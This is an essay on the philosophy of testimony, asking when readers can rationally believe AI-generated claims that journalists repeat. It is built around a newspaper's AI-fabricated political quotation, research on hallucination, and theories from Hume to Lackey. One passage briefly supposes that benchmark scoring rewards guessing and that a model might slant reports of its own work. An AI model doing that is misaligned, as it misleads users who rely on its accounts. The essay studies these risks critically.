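# When it is rational to believe a claim that came from an AI system and was passed on by people

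## How a claim travels from a source through an AI tool and a journalist to a reader

Most of people's beliefs about public affairs come from what others have told them. Philosophers call this *testimony*, which means saying or writing that something is so and offering this to others as a reason to believe it. When one party passes on what another reported, their reports form a *testimonial chain*. A reporter, editor or publisher who passes on someone else's claim is an *intermediary*. AI tools are now part of many of these chains. They search, summarise and quote, and people repeat the results under their own names, often without mentioning the tool. Whether a reader can rationally believe the claim depends on what happened to it on the way, and on how much of that the reader knows or ought to know.

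### The Poilievre quotation

On 14 April 2026 The New York Times ran an article by Matina Stevis-Gridneff, its Canada bureau chief, about Prime Minister Mark Carney securing a majority government. Some Conservative members of Parliament had left their party for Carney's Liberals. The article quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, as saying in a March speech that the defectors were "turncoats" who "should resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow", but he never said this.

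The Canadian journalist Michelle Cyca gives the fullest account of the error in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (2026), published in the magazine The Walrus. On 15 April a reader, Iris, replied to Stevis-Gridneff's post about the Times article on the social network Bluesky. Iris had gone through Poilievre's March speeches, could not find the quote, and asked where it came from. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, sixteen days later. A spokesperson said the delay was because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. By the time of the correction, the quote had also appeared in print, on page A7, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* on the technology blog Pixel Envy.

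In a note under the article, the editors explained that the remark was a "summary of his views about Canadian politics that A.I. rendered as a quotation" and added, "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned." They replaced it with a passage from a speech that Poilievre gave in April. In the last sentence of the note, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) copied onto his blog, they conceded that Poilievre did not call anyone a turncoat in that speech either. He had proposed letting constituents petition to throw out a member who switches parties, whereas the invented quotation contained an insult and a demand for resignations the same night. A reader who assumed that the quotation at least gave the gist of his views would therefore still have misunderstood his position.

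### What each party could see

According to the Times's statement to Cyca, the reporter used an AI tool to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations from it. One of these quotations went into the article, which the paper then edited and published. The paper's spokesperson would not say which tool the reporter used, or whether the paper allows AI-generated text in articles once someone has checked it.

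Stevis-Gridneff was the person in this chain best placed to check the words. She knew they had come from an AI tool, and she had a link to a recording to compare them with. Many journalists use transcription software on their interviews, and Cyca describes a safer way to work with it. The reporter uses the automatic transcript only to find a passage, then goes to the recording and types out the words by hand.

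Editors had less information, and unless the reporter told them more, they saw an ordinary quotation with a speaker and a month. The newspaper's rules should have prevented this. Its AI principles, reproduced in the trade magazine InPublishing, require that any newsroom use of generative AI "begin with factual information vetted by our journalists" and that editors review the result. *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge* (Jackson, 2025) reported that in February 2025 the newspaper also approved AI for jobs such as writing headlines, drafting interview questions and suggesting edits. The journalist already has the facts in those jobs, but here the tool supplied the fact, and the editors' review could not make up for the lack of earlier vetting.

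The reader saw what the editors saw, under the name of a newspaper with a long record. A reader could still catch the error, as Iris did, but with much more work. The reporter could have checked the quotation by playing one video, while Iris had to go through a month of speeches to conclude that the words were not there. Had the quotation come from a private interview, no reader could have checked it that way. Checking became harder at every step, and only the reporter, who could have checked most easily, knew that a machine had produced the words, which would have been a reason to check them.

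Poilievre knew what he had said. But a speaker normally sees a quotation only once it is published, and Cyca asks how many misquoted people would want to challenge one of the world's biggest newspapers.

### How a language model produces a false quotation

A language model is a program that estimates, from a very large body of text, how probable different strings of words are, and uses those estimates to generate new text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the false statements that models make confidently to two stages of training.

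In the first stage, pretraining, the model fits the patterns of its training text. Kalai and colleagues compare generating true statements with an easier job, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. They prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_sort is its error rate when it serves as the sorter on a half-and-half mix of valid and false statements, |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ is a calibration error that is usually small after pretraining. Where false statements far outnumber true ones, then, a model that sorts badly must generate falsehoods about twice as often as it missorts. It sorts worst where facts follow no pattern. Birthdays are their example: for each person there is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones, all equally fluent. If a fifth of the birthdays in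 the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When they asked one leading open model for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them right.

The second stage should fix this, and partly does. But developers guide their work by tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from answering and none from abstaining, so answering has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1−t) points for errors, which makes answering worthwhile only when *p* exceeds a stated threshold *t*. For a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is nine points. Letting the model search the web reduces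 errors, but the scoring still favours a guess when the search is inconclusive.

Like a birthday, the exact words of a speech have one right version and countless plausible wrong ones. Speeches are worse in that a politician's opinions follow a well-documented pattern, so a model without the transcript can still produce a sentence that suits him. This would fit the Times's description of a summary in the form of a transcript, but it remains an inference because the newspaper has not named the tool.

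Giving the model the text helps a great deal. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models sections of four clinical guidelines, asked them 222 questions, and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Apart from trivial formatting differences, every quotation from Claude Opus 5 matched its source, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of Opus 5's claims. When the researchers searched the same sections for better passages, that share rose to 85.1%, so for about three quarters of the claims that had lacked full support, the model had failed to quote text that supported them. Someone who confirmed only that a quotation was genuine would therefore have learned rather little about the claim attached to it. A speech on video is a harder case than a guideline in plain text,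 because the tool may have no transcript to copy from.

### Other faults a claim can pick up on the way

In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and assessed the answers. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) catalogued the mistakes in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which covers most of the ways an AI tool can damage a claim.

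The plainest error is fabrication. When asked about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity produced quotations from the Unite union and the city council that do not appear in the sources it cited. An altered quotation can be harder to spot. ChatGPT quoted the former Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau as speaking of a "stupid trade war", when his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." The Canadian evaluator suspected that ChatGPT had taken the phrase from news outlets that paraphrased him as denouncing a stupid trade war. If so, ChatGPT turned a paraphrase into a quotation, much as happened with Poilievre, and a reader who checked the quotation against those outlets would have been reassured.

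An AI tool can repeat a remark but attribute it to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by his economy minister, although the page it cited had the right name. Journalists who review AI-written text can miss this kind of error too. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used an AI tool belonging to its owner, McClatchy, to make a new version of its reporting on sexual assault allegations against a politician. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026), one sentence combined the experiences of different women, and the reporters whose work it drew on had reviewed the article and let the sentence through. McClatchy maintains that its journalists had confirmed the article as factual, and that an editor changed the line because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses it referred to.

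An AI tool can make a true claim false by overstating it. Perplexity, for example, reported that Czech law bans surrogacy, when the law neither permits nor forbids it. A tool can also mislead with correct figures by leaving out context. ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, which suggests about one in nine. According to the source, only 29 of the 219 events had enough data to judge, so the proportion was 25 in 29.

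An AI tool may repeat a claim that was once true but is now outdated. Copilot said NATO had 30 members, based on a 2023 news story, after Sweden's accession had brought the number to 32. A model may also lack access to newer information. Quebec news outlets do not let chatbots read their content. Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* reports that a McGill University political scientist blamed this for voters not getting accurate and current election information from chatbots.

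No single check catches all of these errors. Playing the recording exposes an invented quotation. Opening the cited page would have corrected the Zelensky attribution, but it would have confirmed the NATO figure, because the page was the real source but was out of date. The fault in the climate figure is clear only from the surrounding text, which few people read when the number matches.

### What makes a belief rational

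A belief is rational, in the sense used here, when the information that the believer has, or should have, supports it, whether or not it is true. On 14 April an ordinary reader of the Times saw a direct quotation attributed to a national leader's public speech, in a newspaper with a correspondent in the country, and had no sign that anything was wrong. Believing the quotation was rational, although it was false. Philosophers who follow David Hume would ask for evidence of the paper's reliability, while those who follow Thomas Reid would let the reader trust it by default, but most readers of the Times could meet either standard. Stevis-Gridneff's position was different because she had the quotation from an AI tool and had not played the video beside it. If Poilievre had happened to use exactly those words, her belief would have been true but no better justified.

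A reader can lose justification for a belief because of a *defeater*, which is information that removes or weakens the support for that belief. A rebutting defeater suggests that the claim is false, as Iris's fruitless search did. An undercutting defeater suggests that the source is unreliable on this occasion, without showing that the claim is false. The news that an AI tool had supplied the words would have been an undercutting defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes doubts that a hearer has from doubts that the hearer ought to have given the evidence. Both count as defeaters, so a reporter who has every reason to doubt a chatbot's transcript but doesn't is in no better position than one who doubts it and prints the words anyway.

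The unread reply on Bluesky is a borderline case. It contained evidence against the quotation and was visible under the reporter's own post from 15 April. Whether she should have seen it depends on how hard a newspaper must look for complaints about its work, and the definition of a defeater does not settle that.

Some philosophers, including Michael Dummett and Tyler Burge, hold that a person at the end of a chain gains knowledge only if the first speaker knew the claim first-hand. Others, such as Jennifer Lackey, reject this condition. If the condition holds, a reader could not have known what Poilievre said even if the tool had produced his actual words by luck, because the words would not have come from him. The reader's belief might still have been rational, so whether a belief is rational is a separate question from whether the chain behind it is sound.

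### Disclosed, undisclosed and suspected AI use

Whether a reader has, or should have, a defeater also depends on what the reader knows about AI's part in the article. Some publishers disclose it, as the newspaper group Advance Publications does for AI-assisted weather reports (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*). A reader of such a report has a possible undercutting defeater from the start. How much it weakens support for the claim depends on how reliable the tool is at that task. A routine forecast drawn from official data gives far less cause for doubt than a quotation from a speech.

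More often the reader isn't told whether AI was used. Russell and colleagues took 200 newspaper articles that an automatic detector had flagged for AI use and found a disclosure in seven. They also checked 200 newspapers for a public policy on AI, and 186 had none. So a missing disclosure is almost no evidence about whether a reporter used AI. Readers of the Carney article had no disclosure until 1 May, and it was reasonable for most of them to believe the article. Such belief becomes less clearly reasonable as more people learn that newsrooms use AI without saying so, because at some point a careful reader ought to take that into account, even if it hasn't occurred to them.

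In the remaining case, someone suspects that AI was involved but has no confirmation. Pixel Envy describes a university professor at an event on AI and art who assumes that AI is now everywhere and acts accordingly. This attitude is understandable, but it gives little guidance because it applies equally to the invented quotation and to every accurate one on the same page. Iris had more useful evidence: a particular sentence, a stated month, and a set of speeches that did not contain the sentence. This evidence would have been a reason to doubt the quotation even if no AI had been involved.

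## Whether to trust by default: Hume, Reid and their successors

Iris searched for Poilievre's words, but nearly everyone else who read the Carney article believed the quotation without checking, as people do with most of what they read in newspapers. Philosophers disagree about what makes that reasonable. Hume's followers, called reductionists, think readers need evidence that a source is reliable, while Reid's followers, who defend default trust, think readers only need to have no reason to doubt it. A long-established newspaper usually meets either standard. The two views could give different answers one step earlier, when a reporter reads a sentence produced by an AI tool. If default trust covers such tools, the reporter can reasonably believe the sentence without any record of the tool's accuracy, as long as there is no warning against it. Whether default trust does cover them depends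 on why philosophers thought people deserved it.

### Hume's argument from experience

David Hume argued in 1748 that trust in testimony must rest on evidence. *Of Miracles*, the tenth section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, is about reports of miracles but starts from testimony in general. Hume argues that nobody can tell by thought alone that one kind of thing goes with another. People infer one from the other only because they have regularly met the two together. He applies this to reports and the events they describe, and concludes that a report supports a belief only as far as experience has shown that reports of that sort match the facts.

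Hume thinks experience shows that human testimony is reliable on the whole. People's memories are fairly good, they are inclined to tell the truth, and they feel shame when caught in a lie. But these are discoveries about human beings, and Hume says that without them "we should never repose the least confidence in human testimony".

For Hume, how much to trust a report depends on what kind of report it is. A person should weigh the cases in which such reports proved true against those in which they proved false. A hundred against fifty leaves the matter doubtful, while a hundred against one gives fairly strong assurance. Gossip about marriages does badly by this standard. Hume writes that in country towns two young people of equal condition cannot meet twice before the neighbourhood pairs them off, and that sensible people ignore such talk until better evidence confirms it. He also finds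 grounds for suspicion when witnesses contradict each other, are few, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently. The more unusual the event, the weaker the evidence a report of it provides.

That last rule made the essay famous, but it is the least helpful one for AI. It protects people against reports of rare events, whereas the quotations that a language model invents tend to be things the speaker might well have said. It would not be surprising, for example, for an opposition leader to call defectors turncoats.

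### Reid's natural trust

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume's, published the opposing view in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). In the chapter reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he argues that God gave people two dispositions that fit together. The *principle of veracity* leads people to tell the truth unless something tempts them not to. Reid says that even the greatest liars tell a hundred truths for each lie, and he compares lying to taking medicine, which nobody does for the taste. The *principle of credulity* inclines people to believe what others tell them.

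Reid's best argument for the second principle is that small children believe what they are told more readily than worldly adults do. If people believed one another because experience had taught them to, belief would grow with experience, so small children would believe nothing and the most worldly adults would believe the most. He adds that most people could not find reasons for believing "the thousandth part of what is told them", and that a promise of honesty could not get trust started, since the hearer would first have to trust the promise itself.

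Reid's account is persuasive as psychology, but the fact that people naturally believe each other does not show that they are right to. Reid answers this by appealing to a benevolent creator who matched our disposition to believe others to their disposition to tell the truth. Without the creator, one can still say that trust is reasonable because people mostly tell the truth, but we seem to learn that from experience, as Hume said.

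Reid did not want adults to believe everything, either. He thought that people learn to suspect some testimony as their reason matures, and that testimony can be much stronger when the witnesses are numerous, disinterested and of good character. Hume listed nearly the same signs. They differ over a hearer who has no signs that the speaker is reliable or unreliable. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall 2026), a master's thesis on trust in AI, gives the example of a new neighbour, a stranger, who mentions that the main road through town is closed. Followers of Reid would believe it, while followers of Hume would want some reason to think the neighbour reliable.

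### Checking testimony with other testimony

Reid's remark about the thousandth part has a modern descendant. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady developed it in *Testimony* (1992), the book that turned the subject into a major field of research, according to Godler, Reich and Miller, in *Social Epistemology as a New Paradigm for Journalism and Media Studies*. Coady confronts the reductionist with a dilemma:

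1. Reductionists say that people may rely on testimony because experience shows that reports usually match the facts.
2. The experience in question is either each person's own or that of people in general.
3. Each person's own experience is far too small. Hardly anyone has checked more than a sliver of the reports they depend on, about births, foreign countries or the insides of their own bodies.
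4. The experience of people in general is large enough, but each person knows about most of it only from other people's reports.
5. So the reductionist either has too little evidence or assumes that testimony is reliable in order to prove it.

Iris's search shows the force of Coady's dilemma. She compared a report with the facts, as Hume would have wanted, but to know which speeches Poilievre gave in March, she presumably had to rely on somebody's archive or list. Still, a recording is better evidence of a speaker's words than a sentence in a newspaper, and using one source to test another is not circular as long as the two could have disagreed. Coady's argument works against an attempt to justify testimony as a whole, but it is a weak objection to someone who asks whether this newspaper, or this tool, gets quotations right.

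Elizabeth Fricker, a philosopher at Oxford, takes up that narrower question. Her *local reductionism* requires the hearer to assess a particular speaker on a particular occasion, using everything the hearer already knows, much of which will have come from other people. It does not try to justify trust in testimony generally. As DuVall sets out the argument of Fricker's 1994 paper, a speaker deserves trust about a claim when she is both sincere in making it and competent on the matter. Speakers are sometimes insincere or incompetent, and it is gullible to presume otherwise. So a hearer should look for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she said, and should believe her only if, on that explanation, she is sincere and competent. People do this unprompted when a friend reports a flying saucer, wondering whether she is joking, has lost her mind or really saw one.

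Fricker can answer the objection that nobody goes through life interrogating everyone by saying that the assessment is usually quick and half-conscious. According to Godler and colleagues, some defenders of default trust rely on the same half-conscious monitoring, together with people's tendency to tell the truth, to keep default trust safe. Fricker and these defenders therefore agree that hearers should stay alert, but disagree about whether a hearer who has noticed nothing wrong still needs a positive reason to believe.

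### Burge's acceptance principle

The American philosopher Tyler Burge has tried to support default trust without a creator and without a survey of human honesty. His *Acceptance Principle*, from a 1993 paper, gives people the right to accept whatever they understand and somebody presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He calls such a right an *entitlement*, and a person can have it without being able to cite any evidence. The philosopher Peter Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument:

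1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, since producing one takes beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, since a rational being forms its beliefs in ways that generally get things right.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth, and a hearer may accept it if nothing tells against it.

Burge acknowledges an objection to the second premise, that rational people lie when it benefits them. He replies that reason has the function of presenting truth regardless of anyone's private interests. A liar may be acting shrewdly, but he works against one of the functions of his own reason. Lying therefore occurs in special situations, and a hearer who sees no sign of one may presume that there isn't one.

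Graham accepts the principle for the sake of argument but doubts this defence of it. He points out that something can have a function without performing it most of the time. The mechanism that makes a rabbit bolt has the function of detecting danger, and it can keep rabbits alive even if most of its alarms are false. Reason could likewise have the function of presenting truth and perform it just often enough to be useful. Graham also notes that much of what people tell each other rests on perception, and that Burge himself came to reject the view that perception must by its nature be reliable. If Graham is right, default trust between people may still be reasonable, but only because of contingent facts about human social life, which need not hold for machines.

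Burge also requires a source to be reliable in *normal conditions*, which Graham takes to be roughly those in which the ability to understand speech developed, through evolution and in each speaker's childhood. This makes an entitlement hard to lose. A hearer who unknowingly leaves normal conditions, for example by entering a town of habitual liars, keeps the entitlement until something reveals the lying.

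### Lackey's two requirements

In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey argues that each camp is half right. For a belief based on testimony to be justified, the speaker's statement must in fact be reliable, and the hearer must have some positive reason to accept it. She supports each condition with a story.

In one of Lackey's examples, a man walking in a forest sees an alien drop a book. It appears to be a diary in English, and its first sentence reports that tigers have eaten some of the alien's companions. The man knows nothing about these beings, including whether they write diaries to record events or to make things up, and whether their words mean what they seem to mean. But he also has no reason to doubt the sentence, so a pure version of default trust would let him believe it. Lackey thinks this would be irrational.

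In the other story, a man has an extremely dependable friend who assures him that a certain woman knows about birds. The friend is wrong. The woman tells the man something about birds that happens to be true, and he believes it. He has excellent reasons for believing her, but she was not a reliable source, so Lackey denies that his belief has the justification that testimony normally gives. Lackey's requirement for hearers is usually easy to meet, because any adult knows a good deal about when people tell the truth. It is harder to meet when the speaker is of an unfamiliar kind.

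### From the newspaper back to the tool

Hume would have a reader of the Carney article consider how accurate quotations in established newspapers had been, and their record was good. He could add that a newspaper has a great deal to lose if it is publicly caught printing a false one. Fricker would have the reader look for the best explanation of why the quotation was printed, which was that somebody at the Times had heard or read the speech. That explanation was false, but a reader with only the article had no better one. Reid and Burge would let the reader believe the quotation without any of this, since they had no reason to doubt it.

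Lackey would agree that the reader had good reasons. But a newspaper that passes on an unreliable source's words and vouches for them is in much the same position as the dependable friend in her second story. Her other requirement fails, so the reader's belief lacked justification, though the reader did nothing wrong. One could object that the newspaper is the speaker and that its reliability should be judged by its quotations over the years. Lackey, though, looks at the reliability of the statement, and this statement came from a process with no check in it. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a belief can be rational and still lack a justification that depends on what happened elsewhere.

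Nobody questions the sincerity of the editors' colleague, and Reid and Burge would permit them to take her word. Fricker would want them to consider her competence too, which here meant whether she had heard the speech, and they could have asked her. The newspaper's AI principles are closer to Fricker's view, since they require an editor to review work that involved generative AI whether or not anything looks wrong. A newsroom has good reason to be stricter than a philosopher would be with a private individual, because many readers come to believe what one reporter believes. Still, journalists often trust people by default. Godler and colleagues describe Israeli reporters who telephone Israelis abroad about a hurricane or a flood and take their accounts at face value. A reporter in Tel Aviv has few other ways to learn what a street in Florida looks like, whereas the reporter in the Poilievre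 case had a video.

When the quotation first appeared on the reporter's screen, Hume would have asked how often quotations from such a tool match the recordings. The EBU's toolkit had documented invented and altered quotations the year before. The reporter's good experience with the tool would count in favor of trusting it, but only if she had compared its earlier quotations with the originals. Fricker would require her to explain why the tool produced the sentence. One possible explanation is that the language model composed it to fit, and nothing on the screen ruled this out. Neither of Lackey's requirements would be met unless the reporter had evidence about how this tool handles speeches. Even on the most generous reading of Reid and Burge, on which default trust covers AI tools, that trust gives way to reasons for doubt. A journalist whose newspaper's rules call for vetting AI output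 has such a reason before she types her question.

On all of these views, the reporter should therefore check the video. The views would differ over someone who has never heard that chatbots make things up, such as a child asking a first homework question. That person has no reason for doubt, so whether it is rational to believe the answer depends on whether default trust extends to AI at all.

### Whether default trust extends to AI

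Burge himself once extended it to a computer. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Their proof relied on a program that worked through more than 1,800 cases, too many to follow by hand. Some philosophers concluded that the result was experimental, and only as good as the evidence that computers work. Burge argued in 1998 that mathematicians have a prima facie entitlement to accept the print-outs that does not depend on such evidence. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain why. The program did what Appel and Haken would have done themselves, case by case, and at any moment they could have said which map it was on and what it was checking. Trusting such a program, which Duede and Davey call *mathematically transparent*, amounts to trusting one's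 own reasoning carried out faster.

Nobody can follow a language model in this way. A user who sees a quotation cannot tell whether the system copied it from a transcript or composed it. Duede and Davey conclude that the output of such a system gives only inductive grounds for belief, the kind that Hume described. They also point out that if a model writes out a proof in a suitable form, a simple and transparent program can check each step, and the mathematician can then trust the checker without trusting the model. Quotations can be checked in a similar way. A program that searches an official transcript for an exact string of words does only what a clerk could do by hand, and it would have found no match for the sentence about turncoats. The entitlement that Burge defended would cover the search program but not the chatbot.

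A more popular argument is that a tool has no motive to lie. Hume warned against witnesses with an interest in what they affirm, and Reid thought that nobody lies without some temptation. A chatbot has no election to win or editor to impress, so perhaps it deserves more trust than a politician's press officer or a tired reporter.

But Fricker asks for competence as well as sincerity. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) illustrates the difference between a mere source and an informant with the thermometer, which people test for calibration and never for honesty. A thermometer has no motive to lie but can still be five degrees out. Reid said the greatest liars misled people about once in a hundred statements. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had nothing to gain by misquoting a clinical guideline, but 31% of its quotations did not match the source.

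Hume's reasons for believing witnesses include their inclination to tell the truth and their shame at being caught in a falsehood, and a system without interests has no such motives. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present language models also lack the capacity for *discursive respect*. When one person comes to know something because another tells them, the speaker is normally disposed to take the hearer's goal into account and to get things right for the hearer's sake. If language models are incapable of this, they may pass on knowledge only as a reliable clock does, and we would need a record of their accuracy before trusting them. Almotahari takes no side between reductionists and their opponents, but the argument is a difficulty for anyone who bases default trust on the cooperative character of conversation.

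The no-motive argument also assumes that training leaves nothing in an AI system that works like a motive. Kalai and colleagues explain that most of the tests developers use reward guessing over admitting ignorance, so a developer who works towards high scores on them encourages something rather like Reid's temptation. If a model also came to slant its reports on its own work for a certain kind of task, its errors would follow a pattern, and a user who had checked it only on other tasks would be misled by its record.

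A subtler argument for trusting language models is that they learn from an enormous body of human writing, most of it by people who were trying to tell the truth, so their output may inherit some of that writing's credibility. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) accepts that the output descends from human testimony, but argues that this history supports a model's output only where the corrections that tied the original statements to the facts have survived selection and training. The paper predicts that broad patterns of a practice will survive better than the identity of a source, the origin of a claim, or exact wording, and a quotation consists of those three things. Someone may therefore be reasonable in accepting a model's description of the general outline of a debate over floor-crossing in Canada, but should be much slower to accept its account of what a party leader said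 on the subject in March.

Reid would probably not have extended his principle of credulity to a chatbot, since he based it on a natural human tendency to tell the truth. For signs that do not come from people he had a separate *inductive principle*, by which people who have often found two things together expect to find them together again. This is how smoke becomes a sign of fire. Reid says that natural signs never mislead, and that mistakes arise when people interpret them rashly, often by generalising from a few instances. If the words on a chatbot's screen are signs of this second sort, users have to learn from repeated comparison what the words go with, and Reid's scheme leads to the same conclusion as Hume's.

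It is harder to say whether Burge's argument covers AI systems. Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, rests the entitlement on a conceptual relation between assertions, reason and truth, not on human nature. As Graham remarks, the source could just as well be a Martian or an intelligent blob. The argument would therefore cover an AI system that was rational in the relevant sense, and it becomes more plausible that some are as they improve at reasoning. But the argument's first premise is that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source. People had little reason to question this when only people produced fluent prose. A fluent sentence from a chatbot may come from reasoning about the evidence or from the statistics of similar sentences, and it looks the same either way. It is also unclear what Burge's account implies for children who learn to understand speech partly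 from chatbots. Their normal conditions may differ from those of today's adults, who learned when only people talked.

Fricker's alternative to default trust, monitoring the speaker, gives people little to go on when the speaker is a chatbot. Godler and colleagues suggest how a journalist who cannot judge a technical claim can still judge the people making it. For example, two experts disagreed about whether Israel's Iron Dome missile defence worked as well as officials claimed. The critic, from MIT, made a point about interception angles that the other expert, who had long been affiliated with the industry that built the system, never rebutted. A reporter could notice both the missing rebuttal and the affiliation without knowing any ballistics. A chatbot, however, has no career to look up, and it sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*,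 surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new kind of challenge to those strategies.

DuVall considers language models under reductionism, default trust and the combined view, and concludes that none of the three justifies a belief formed merely on a model's say-so. DuVall also makes the milder claim that trusting a model takes a lot of work on the hearer's part. The milder claim fits the evidence better, because a tool can earn trust by Hume's standard. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the text of a guideline, all of its quotations matched. Someone who knows that result has a respectable reason to believe the next quotation the same model takes from a document it has been given. That reason does not extend to a different tool asked to find remarks in a video, because a track record supports trust only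 in the tools and tasks it covers.

### When the practice behind the trust changes

Readers trust quotations in newspapers because reporters have traditionally heard or read the words before printing them. Some reporters could stop doing this without readers being able to tell from the paper. The Poilievre case is mainly evidence of a lapse rather than a change of practice, since the reporter did not follow a vetting rule that was in force. It is hard to say how many other reporters have done the same, because newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI.

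On Burge's account, as Graham presents it, an isolated error by a reliable source doesn't remove the reader's entitlement to believe it, because the entitlement never guaranteed truth on every occasion. A general decline in reliability would take readers out of normal conditions, but they would still be entitled to believe until they had a reason to think that conditions had changed. Hume's story of an Indian prince leads to much the same result. The prince refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost, and Hume says that he "reasoned justly", since nothing in his experience resembled it. The prince was wrong about ice, but he was right to rely on his experience. A reader who has met thousands of accurate quotations and therefore trusts an invented one makes the same kind of mistake, except that the reader accepts something false and the prince rejected something true.

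But Hume bases trust in a report on experience with reports of its kind, and the reader's experience is of quotations that reporters checked. A quotation that a reporter copied from a chatbot looks the same in print, so the reader treats it as the same kind. The belief is still rational, but the reader's experience is now a less reliable guide to whether the next quotation is accurate, and the reader cannot tell how much less reliable.

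This loss counts immediately under Lackey's requirement that the source actually be reliable, but under accounts that consider only the reader's information, it doesn't count until the news gets out. Her requirement gives readers little guidance, because they can't act on a change they haven't been told about. It is more useful to the newspaper, which can see the change and is the only party able to reverse it. Kenneth Boyd's *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces* (2022), which is mainly about social media, holds that people who receive shared information acquire certain rights when they can reasonably expect that the community has vetted it to some standard. Applied to newspapers, this would mean that a reader's expectation can stay reasonable after the vetting has stopped, and that the reader then has a complaint against those who let it stop.

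The correction of 1 May ended this state of ignorance for anyone who read it. By Hume's arithmetic, a single error against hundreds of accurate quotations should hardly reduce a reader's trust, but that is right only if the errors that come to light are a fair sample of all errors, and they probably are not. Iris could discover this one because Poilievre had made his speeches in public. Readers would probably have counted an invented quotation from a private interview as accurate.

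## Who answers for a claim that an AI produced and a person repeated

When Iris wanted to know where the quotation about turncoats came from, she asked the reporter. The AI tool had produced the words, but asking the tool would have been odd. People who ask where a claim came from usually want someone to justify it or take it back. Whether an AI tool can do either depends on what kind of thing its output is, and philosophers disagree widely about that.

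### What kind of thing the output is

On the most modest answer, a chatbot's output is an instrument reading, like the number on a thermometer. The philosopher Ernest Sosa holds that an instrument can justify a belief if it is reliable in the situation and the user has some good reason to think so, such as its past results or another person's word. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, discusses an objection from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so by Sosa's standard nobody could justifiably believe a clock. Iizuka replies that people who look at a clock believe only that it is about 1:55, and that they need the clock to be stable. A person can learn the time from a clock they always keep ten minutes fast, but not from one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

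The other difficulty matters more for chatbots, because a chatbot's output is already a claim, while a thermometer's user has to turn the reading into one. The reporter received a finished sentence that came from a speaker.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, explains that most theories don't count AI output as testimony because they require a testifier to intend to inform, to be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and to be able to betray a person's trust, not merely disappoint it. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", although she allows that passengers can learn from them. Sanford Goldberg points out that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the user and never the computer.

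Freiman agrees that machines lack all three qualities. But people do form beliefs from sentences that machines compose, and an earlier paper by Freiman and Miller called such outputs *quasi-testimony* without developing the idea. The more developed version, *AI-testimony*, has three conditions. The output must state a proposition or let the user infer one. An AI must have generated it and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved. Receiving it must also feel to the user much like hearing the same thing from a person. A sentence about vaccination totals that a health chatbot assembles from a database is AI-testimony, but a text message that a phone reads aloud is the testimony of the person who wrote it.

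Freiman's category of AI-testimony helps to describe the reporter's mistake. The link on her screen led to a recording, which would have given her Poilievre's own testimony through a device. She took the quotation for his words too, but the tool had generated it, so it was AI-testimony. Her readers did not receive AI-testimony, because she and her editors stood between them and the tool. Freiman's category therefore covers only the first step of the chain.

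Some philosophers doubt that new categories are worth adding. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* accepts that AI can testify and argues that the category of quasi-testimony is unnecessary. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, would keep the old concepts and treat an AI as if it were a human testifier wherever the comparison is useful, without believing that it is one. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, compares learning from a chatbot to learning from fiction. Bell's suggestion is the easiest of these to use in a newsroom, where an editor can ask the same questions about an AI tool's sentence that she would ask about a colleague's.

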